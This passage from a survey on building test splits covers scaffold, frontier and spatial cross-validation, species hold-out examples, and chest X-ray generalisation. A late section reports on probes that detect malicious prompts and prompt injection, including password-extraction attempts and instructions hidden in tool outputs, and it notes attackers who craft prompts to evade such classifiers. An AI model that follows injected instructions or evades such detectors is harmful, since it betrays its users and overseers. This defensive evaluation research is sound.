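On the maxmin split, which selects test molecules that are far from all others, KANO ranked second and GeoDILI last of the five models. On later compounds, GeoDILI ranked first and KANO last. KPGT fell to third because of one dataset, ClinTox, which has very few toxic compounds. Without it, KPGT would still lead.

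Across all 21 models, the rank correlation with performance on later compounds is 0.86 for the random split, 0.82 for the scaffold split and 0.70 for the maxmin split. With so few models, these differences could be due to chance, and a few weak models that did badly on every test raise all three correlations. Still, the harder structural splits were no better than the random split at predicting which models would do well on later compounds, even though the random split overstated the scores most.

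*Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) ranked strategies for choosing which molecules to test against HIV and also found almost the same order under random and scaffold splits. But it compared the splits with each other, not with later outcomes. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes an older, contrary finding that chemists call the Kubinyi paradox, in which the models with the best cross-validation scores were the worst at predicting new compounds. It attributes this to many datasets containing only a few chemical series.

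Sometimes no split of the available data can reveal a failure. The BELKA dataset comes from a DNA-encoded library, a huge mixture of molecules that chemists assemble from shared building blocks and label with DNA tags. About 2,000 teams competed to predict which molecules bind to proteins. Lavertu and colleagues cite a later analysis that found none beat random guessing on the test molecules designed to be unlike the training data. Those test molecules lack the triazine ring found in every training molecule, so any molecules a researcher held out from the training data would still have contained the ring.

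Comparing molecules can reveal a mismatch between training and production data before anyone measures a label. ReLaG compares the distances between training communities with the distances from production communities to training communities. It measures the mismatch between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses the threshold $\tau$ with the smallest mismatch. For BELKA, the mismatch never fell below 0.98. This comparison cannot detect a concept shift because it uses no labels.

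### Are scaffold splits too easy?

A scaffold split can leave a near-copy of a test molecule in the training set, as the example of benzoic and nicotinic acid showed. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024) address this problem in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*. According to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), their models scored much better on 60 datasets of cancer cell lines under scaffold splits than under splits based on clusters of similar molecules. However, they compared scaffold splits with a harder split of the same data, not with the outcome of a later drug screen. The result shows that scaffold splits leave easy test cases, but whether those cases inflate the score depends on how many of them a real screen would contain.

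*KinDEL* (2024) is a dataset of molecules from a DNA-encoded library. Its molecules have about 300,000 different scaffolds, many of which occur only once, and the most common is a plain benzene ring, so grouping by scaffold does little to keep similar molecules together. KinDEL instead uses the usual alternative, clustering by similarity. It represents each molecule by 1,024 yes-or-no features for small substructures and compresses these to ten numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. It then clusters the molecules using these numbers and repeatedly assigns the largest remaining cluster to whichever set is currently smallest.

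The survey also reports that Walters objects to such splits because UMAP preserves only part of the similarity between molecules, and because the clusters can differ so much in size that scores become erratic. Other researchers use Lo-Hi, which discards molecules until no test molecule is too similar to a training one. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) used it for every dataset because scaffold splits do not control that similarity.

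Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, went further and held out the most isolated molecules. They give each scaffold group $s$ the score

$$q_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{rank}(r_s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{rank}(d_s)$$

where $r_s$ is the group's distance from the middle of the dataset, $d_s$ is its average distance to the ten nearest groups, and both ranks run from 0 to 1. The groups with the highest scores form the test set, which they call the frontier. The table compares the resulting ROC-AUC, in percent, with that under other splits, for an MLP that receives each molecule's substructures.

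| Property | Scaffold | Lo-Hi | DataSAIL | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 87.9 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 |
| Absorbed in the intestine | 71.7 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 53.8 |
| Causes liver injury | 81.1 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 58.4 |

The frontier split was hardest on average, but DataSAIL's split was harder for predicting intestinal absorption. When predicting how strongly a drug binds to proteins in the blood, the model did slightly better under DataSAIL's split than under the scaffold split. The splits therefore don't fall on a single scale of hardness from which one could choose a realistic setting.

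The score of 40.9% is worse than guessing. With increasing isolation, the share of molecules that cross the blood–brain barrier fell from 65% to 14%, while the model's average predicted probability of crossing rose from 71% to 91%. A GNN scored 65.9% on the same frontier molecules, so part of the failure was specific to the simpler model.

Tests on "new scaffolds" can differ widely, even for this one property. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports that a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) scored 97.2% under random splits and 95.9% on average over 200 scaffold splits. Akula and colleagues' GCN fell from 93% to 65% on one scaffold split. The models and inputs differ, but the scaffold splits were also built differently. The 200 splits shuffled the scaffold groups before filling the training set,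 so common scaffolds could end up in the test set, whereas OGB's split reserves rare ones for testing. A chemist who expects to make variants of common drugs should give more weight to results from shuffled splits, and one who is exploring unusual molecules should give more weight to results from splits like OGB's. Zheng and colleagues describe the frontier as a stress test, not a forecast of a real drug project.

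### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have debated the same question about predictive maps. Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. Their model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass under random cross-validation, but it explained almost none when they tested it only on areas far from the training data. They concluded that random validation had hidden the model's failure because neighbouring patches of forest resemble each other.

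Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is an average over all the places on it, and many of these may be near a surveyed plot. Suppose a model's typical error is 30 tonnes per hectare near surveyed plots and 60 far from them, and 90% of the map is near a plot. The map's average error is then 33. A random split of evenly spread plots would give an estimate of about 30, and a test only on remote areas would give 60.

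In their experiment with biomass maps, random cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. Both did badly when the surveyed plots were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation did worse. They recommend measuring biomass at locations sampled randomly from the whole map, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy without any assumption about how neighbouring places are related.

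The two papers largely address different questions. Ploton and colleagues' result is good evidence that the satellite data contain little information about biomass in an unsurveyed region, but poor evidence about the average accuracy of a map that surveyed plots cover well. The same argument applies directly to graphs, with labelled nodes in place of surveyed plots. Ploton and colleagues' test corresponds to Bazhenov and colleagues' locality split, which trains on one region of a network.

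A random split gives the right estimate when the labelled items are a random sample of the items that need predictions. If a shop labels a random 8% of its catalogue and uses a GNN to label the rest, a random split of the labelled products gives an unbiased estimate of the GNN's accuracy on the rest, apart from the small effect of training on fewer labels. If the shop labels only its bestsellers, a random split measures accuracy only on bestsellers. Filling in missing protein functions falls between these two cases, because biologists do not choose at random which proteins to study.

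Holding out a whole group can also underestimate the final model's performance, because developers usually retrain on all their labelled data before using the model. *CheS-Mapper 2.0 for visual validation of (Q)SAR models* describes five neighbouring compounds in a dataset on absorption through the gut wall. A model trained without any of the five had a mean error of 0.86 on them. When the researchers left out only one compound at a time, the mean error was 0.58. The lower figure is a better guide to how the final model would do on another compound of that kind, but the higher one is more useful for a kind of compound that nobody has measured.

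A test that is too hard to estimate average performance can still be useful for measuring variation. In medicine, researchers sometimes hold out one part of a dataset at a time, such as one clinic. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, points out that this measures how much performance varies rather than its average. A hospital about to adopt a model may care more about the range than the average, since it does not know where in that range its own patients will fall.

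### Test sets chosen to be difficult

Some recent tools create hard test sets without using species, dates or any other real-world property. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) selects extreme items for the test set. It approximates the feature table $X$ as a product $WH$ of two tables with no negative numbers. Each row of $H$ is an archetype, an extreme profile that need not match any real item, and $W$ records how much each archetype contributes to each item. BenchMake creates one archetype for each test item needed, then puts the closest unused real item to each archetype in the test set.

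Barnard reports lower model scores under BenchMake's splits on eight of ten datasets and calls these splits superior because their training and test sets differ more. But BenchMake is designed to produce that difference, and none of the ten comparisons includes results from later use. The measured differences are also a poor guide to difficulty. For ogbg-molhiv, her statistics are nearly the same for OGB's scaffold split and a random one, yet Hu and colleagues' GIN scored 5.7 points lower under the scaffold split.

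A split can make training and test data easy to tell apart without lowering a model's accuracy. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, collected 31 splitting methods in one software library and tested several of them on text. One method divided sentences from film reviews so that a classifier could tell training from test sentences with a ROC-AUC of 99.5%, yet the sentiment model's accuracy did not fall. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which hardly affected the model.

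In their simplest example, a model must tell apart two interleaved crescents of points. The same type of model scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits designed to be hard. Each score is correct for its own test set, and nothing in the data determines which one a user should expect. Some of the methods also select items that can be hard for any model, because they lie near the boundary between classes or have labels that are unusual for their surroundings.

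Splits of this kind are more useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models than for predicting accuracy in use. Larson and Shah trained ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents from the page image alone, and LayoutLMv3 to classify them from the image, text and layout. LayoutLMv3 led by 4.3 points on the random split and by 13.7 when whole clusters of similar-looking pages were missing from the training set. The larger lead is a reason to prefer LayoutLMv3 if unfamiliar page designs are likely, but its 80.0% score on the cluster split is not a forecast of its accuracy on those designs. The hardest splitting method also varied between datasets, so a developer who tries only one may miss an important weakness.

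## How to test whether a learned model generalises to new groups

Since a hard split need not resemble future use, a researcher who wants to know whether a model works on new groups should start from the claim and build the split to fit it:

1. Name the population that the claim is about. "The model predicts protein functions" could refer to the unlabelled proteins of well-studied species, to other vertebrates or to any organism, and each claim needs different test data.
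2. Choose the attribute that separates this population from the training data. For other vertebrates, the attribute is species. For any organism, it should be a larger branch of the tree of life, because a model tested on human proteins gets a lot of help from labelled mouse proteins.
3. Keep a random split with the same set sizes for comparison. Without it, a low score on new species could just mean that the task is hard.
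4. Hold out each group in turn, because any one group may be unusually easy or difficult.
5. Decide whether the model may process the test inputs, without their labels, during training. This should match the intended use.
6. Report each group's score as well as the mean, because a good mean can hide a group on which the model is useless.

The fifth decision is easy to get wrong because test inputs can enter through minor steps. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) studied GNNs pretrained on a whole graph, including the features and edges of test nodes. Without changing any weights, they recalculated the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its values, again on the whole graph. Before this change, the measured benefit of pretraining was 6.4 points higher with a briefly trained classifier than with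 a more carefully fitted one. Afterwards, the two measurements differed by 0.6 points. In a test for newly sequenced organisms, such statistics should be calculated from the training species alone.

### An example with eight species

Suppose a network contains eight species with 3,000 labelled proteins each, and a GNN predicts whether a protein has a certain function. A researcher trains eight models, each on seven species, and tests each on the remaining one. For comparison, the researcher also divides all 24,000 proteins at random into eight equal parts and holds out each part in turn. In both designs, each model trains on 21,000 proteins and every protein is tested once, so each species gets two scores for the same proteins, one from each design. The accuracies below are invented.

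| Species | Species held out (%) | Random split (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 84 | 88 | 4 |
| Human | 81 | 86 | 5 |
| Zebrafish | 79 | 87 | 8 |
| Fruit fly | 78 | 85 | 7 |
| Roundworm | 76 | 86 | 10 |
| Yeast | 74 | 84 | 10 |
| Thale cress | 70 | 83 | 13 |
| *E. coli* | 66 | 81 | 15 |
| Mean | 76 | 85 | 9 |

The standard deviation of the eight held-out scores, and the standard error of their mean, are

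$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(a_i - 76)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{242}{7}} \approx 5.9, \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 2.1$$

With eight observations, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, so the mean accuracy on new species is probably between 71% and 81%. The range for a single new species is wider, from about 61% to 91%.

A researcher who treated the 24,000 proteins as independent would get a standard error of 0.28 points, more than seven times too small. Proteins of the same species share whatever makes that species easy or hard. If accuracy varies between species with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for a single protein within a species, then the mean over $S$ species with $n$ proteins each has the variance

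$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Sn}$$

In the example, $\tau$ is about 5.8 points and $\sigma$ about 43. With one test species and 3,000 proteins, the standard error is 5.88 points. Testing on 30,000 proteins of that species would only reduce it to 5.83, while adding seven more species would reduce it to 2.1. Thousands of proteins from one species give a precise estimate of accuracy on that species, but only one observation of how accuracy varies between species. Someone who held out only the mouse would report 84% accuracy with an apparent standard error of 0.7 points, and could not estimate $\tau$.

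Repeating training runs does not increase the number of independent test groups. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) makes this point about image models, where five runs on each of 14 test groups do not amount to 70 independent groups.

The random split helps to explain the low score for *E. coli*. When held out, *E. coli* scores 10 points below the mean for held-out species, but it also scores 4 points below the mean under the random split, when the model has labels from it. So about 4 of the 10 points arise because *E. coli* is hard to predict, and the other 6 because it loses more than the average species when its labels are missing. Comparing the two scores for each species also makes the estimated loss more precise, because much of the variation in difficulty affects both scores and cancels. The mean difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 1.3.

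These standard errors are approximate because any two of the eight models share six training species, so their scores are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of such cross-validation is unbiased for all data. The eight species are also not a random sample of living things. Human and mouse are close relatives, so a researcher making a claim about distant organisms should hold out all three vertebrates together.

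Eight species is also a small sample for comparing models. If two models were equally good, one or the other would win on at least seven of the eight species about 7% of the time, and on all eight less than 1% of the time.

### Which data to use for choosing a model

The researcher also has to choose validation data. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes three options: data that resemble the training groups, the test group, or neither.

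Validation data from the training groups are the easiest to obtain, but using them to choose a model favours cues that work only in those groups. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six searches for the best training settings on polyp and breast images. In five of them, the settings that did best on validation images from the training sources were not the best on at least one test set from another source. The searches did not establish that choosing those settings measurably reduced accuracy.

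If the validation data resemble the test group, the group is no longer new, because its labels have influenced the model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the extreme case, in which researchers choose settings on the test set itself. They trained 36,000 models and picked the best of 30 random settings each time. Choosing on the test set instead of a validation set raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

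That result is reassuring for random splits, where the training and test data come from the same distribution. The inflation could be much larger with a new group. Suppose 30 settings have the same average accuracy over all species, but the accuracy of each varies between species with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is about two standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the settings on the test species would add about 6 points that would not recur on the next species.

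The third option is to validate on another new group, for instance by training on six species, validating on a seventh and testing on an eighth. This should penalise models that rely on cues specific to the training species, and it usually raised test scores slightly in *GOOD*'s experiments.

Zaveri's results are less encouraging. He gave each image classifier 64 possible settings and kept the 16 with the best validation scores on familiar groups. He then held out each training group in turn and chose the settings with the highest value of

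$$\text{mean accuracy over held-out groups} - \text{standard deviation over held-out groups}$$

He fixed this rule before testing it on two new datasets with 14 test groups. Compared with choosing the settings that scored best on familiar groups, the rule changed accuracy by an average of +0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). Accuracy rose on five groups and fell on nine, with changes ranging from −4.3 to +2.7 points.

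One possible reason is that each validation model trains on one group fewer than the final model, so the best settings may differ. Another is that the rule had only three or nine held-out groups to use, depending on the dataset, which may be too few to choose between settings that perform almost equally well. The result may also differ from that of *GOOD* because *GOOD*'s validation groups probably differ from its training groups in much the same way as its test groups do. Validating on a new group is still sensible when there are many groups and their differences resemble those expected in future groups, but it may not help.

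Reweighting familiar validation data is another possibility. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a 2007 method by Sugiyama and colleagues that multiplies each validation loss by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of the training and test inputs. Under covariate shift,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell(y, f(x))] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

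so the weighted average estimates the loss on the test group without using its labels. It needs the training data to cover every kind of input in the test group, which is doubtful for a distant species, and it fails if the relation of label to input changes.

The choice of validation data can matter more than the method under study. The same paper cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who found that well-tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for new groups when all of them followed the same selection procedure. Researchers who report a result for a new method therefore need to describe how they chose its settings.

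### How repeated splits leak test labels

Testing on several random splits makes a result less dependent on one lucky division of the data, but tuning on all of them can let test labels influence the choice of hyperparameters. Platonov and Prokhorenkova noticed this problem in two datasets that come with ten random splits, each with 50% of nodes for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing. A test node in one split can be a validation node in another. If the ten splits are independent, a given test node has a $1 - 0.75^9$, or about 92%, chance of being in at least one of the other nine validation sets. If researchers choose one set of hyperparameters by its average validation score over the ten splits, nearly every test label has influenced the choice. Platonov and Prokhorenkova therefore used only the first split.

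This removes the leak, but the result then depends on a single split. Researchers could instead tune separately for each split, using only that split's validation set, or set aside one test set at the start and draw repeated training and validation sets from the rest.

Rotating the test species can leak information in the same way. If the researcher in the example picks the hyperparameters with the best mean score across the eight held-out species, the data from each species influences the choice of the model later tested on it. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the search for each test species using only the other seven. With 30 settings and each of the seven species used for validation in turn, that takes 8 × 7 × 30 = 1,680 training runs, plus eight final ones. Using one validation species per test species reduces the search to 240 runs.

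Random seeds need similar care, because some settings may score best only through a lucky training run. Copetti and colleagues chose settings using one set of seeds, then retrained models with those settings on different seeds before reporting their scores.

### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

The same problems occur in models that don't use graphs. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each classifier on new patients from those hospitals and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The scores are ROC-AUC in percent.

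| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

The model trained on both hospitals was no better at finding pneumonia in those hospitals than in Indiana, scoring 73.3% within NIH and 80.5% within Mount Sinai. Its apparent 11.6-point drop in Indiana comes from comparing that result with the pooled score, which is high because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using nothing else in the X-rays, gives 86.1%. A classifier trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the two hospitals' images, partly by using the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. The procedure calls for separate scores for each hospital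 because they reveal this problem.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether a model that relies on the hospital to predict pneumonia does worse at other hospitals. They drew training samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at both, the model scored 73.9% on the pooled test set and 73.2% in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 89.9%, while the Indiana score fell to 64.1%. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but all four unequal samples gave lower Indiana scores than the balanced one.

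### Malicious prompts from 17 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar pattern in classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models. The classifiers are probes, simple models that take a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin pooled about 105,000 prompts from public datasets, 47% of them malicious, and compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with holding out each of 17 datasets in turn. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, ROC-AUC was 99.6% in cross-validation and 91.2% on held-out datasets. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

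Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can often get the label right by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But this can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

The official test sets, which six of the datasets provide, did not reveal the problem. The probe's ROC-AUC on them was 99.7%, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% on the official test set but 79.4% when Fomin held the whole dataset out of training.

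The averages hide large differences between datasets. Accuracy on held-out data ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on a set of everyday questions. On InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, the probe that used Llama-3.1-8B's activations detected 98.9% of attacks, while the probe that used the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B's activations detected none. Both probes had scored above 99% in cross-validation.

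The pooled figure of 91.2% needs some caution because it comes from ranking prompts by the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If the probes' scales differ, the combined ranking will be worse than any one probe's. Fomin could not calculate a separate ROC-AUC for each dataset, because 11 of them have only one class. Seven methods for reducing reliance on the dataset, including reweighting and removing the activation directions that identify it, changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

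Near-copies of training examples in a random test set can widen the gap between random and group splits. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a text classifier was 100.0% accurate on a random split and 75.5% accurate when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training. In the random split, 70.1% of test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Removing such near-copies and repeating the random split would show how much of the 24.5-point gap they account for.

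Researchers should also test a simple baseline on both splits. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used probes to grade language learners' essays from nine collections. Average agreement with the official grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.587 on a random split to 0.379 on held-out collections. A baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over this baseline therefore shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, which undermines their usefulness more than the drop itself does. Some of the drop may come from the collections' different rating methods.

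### Failures that no available group can reveal

Rotating the held-out group tests a model only under conditions that occur in at least one group. Zech and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, it might do well at every held-out hospital and still miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

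A test can also miss rare failures by chance. If a model fails on a tenth of all species, a random sample of eight species has a 43% chance of including none of those it fails on. A sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures are optimistic for biology, because researchers mostly label species that are easy to study. If the model fails only on organisms with few recorded associations, testing it on more well-studied species will not reveal the failures.

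Fomin points out that datasets built with similar methods have the same weakness, and that none represents an attacker who studies the classifier and writes prompts to evade it. Testing against such an attacker requires people or programs that search for prompts the classifier misses.

Researchers can sometimes supply the missing condition. They could collect X-rays taken before treatment, or delete most of a test species' edges to imitate an organism biologists have barely studied. Random deletion would imitate such an organism imperfectly, because the associations biologists record first are probably not a random selection. If researchers can neither find nor create the condition, they should not claim that the model generalises to it.
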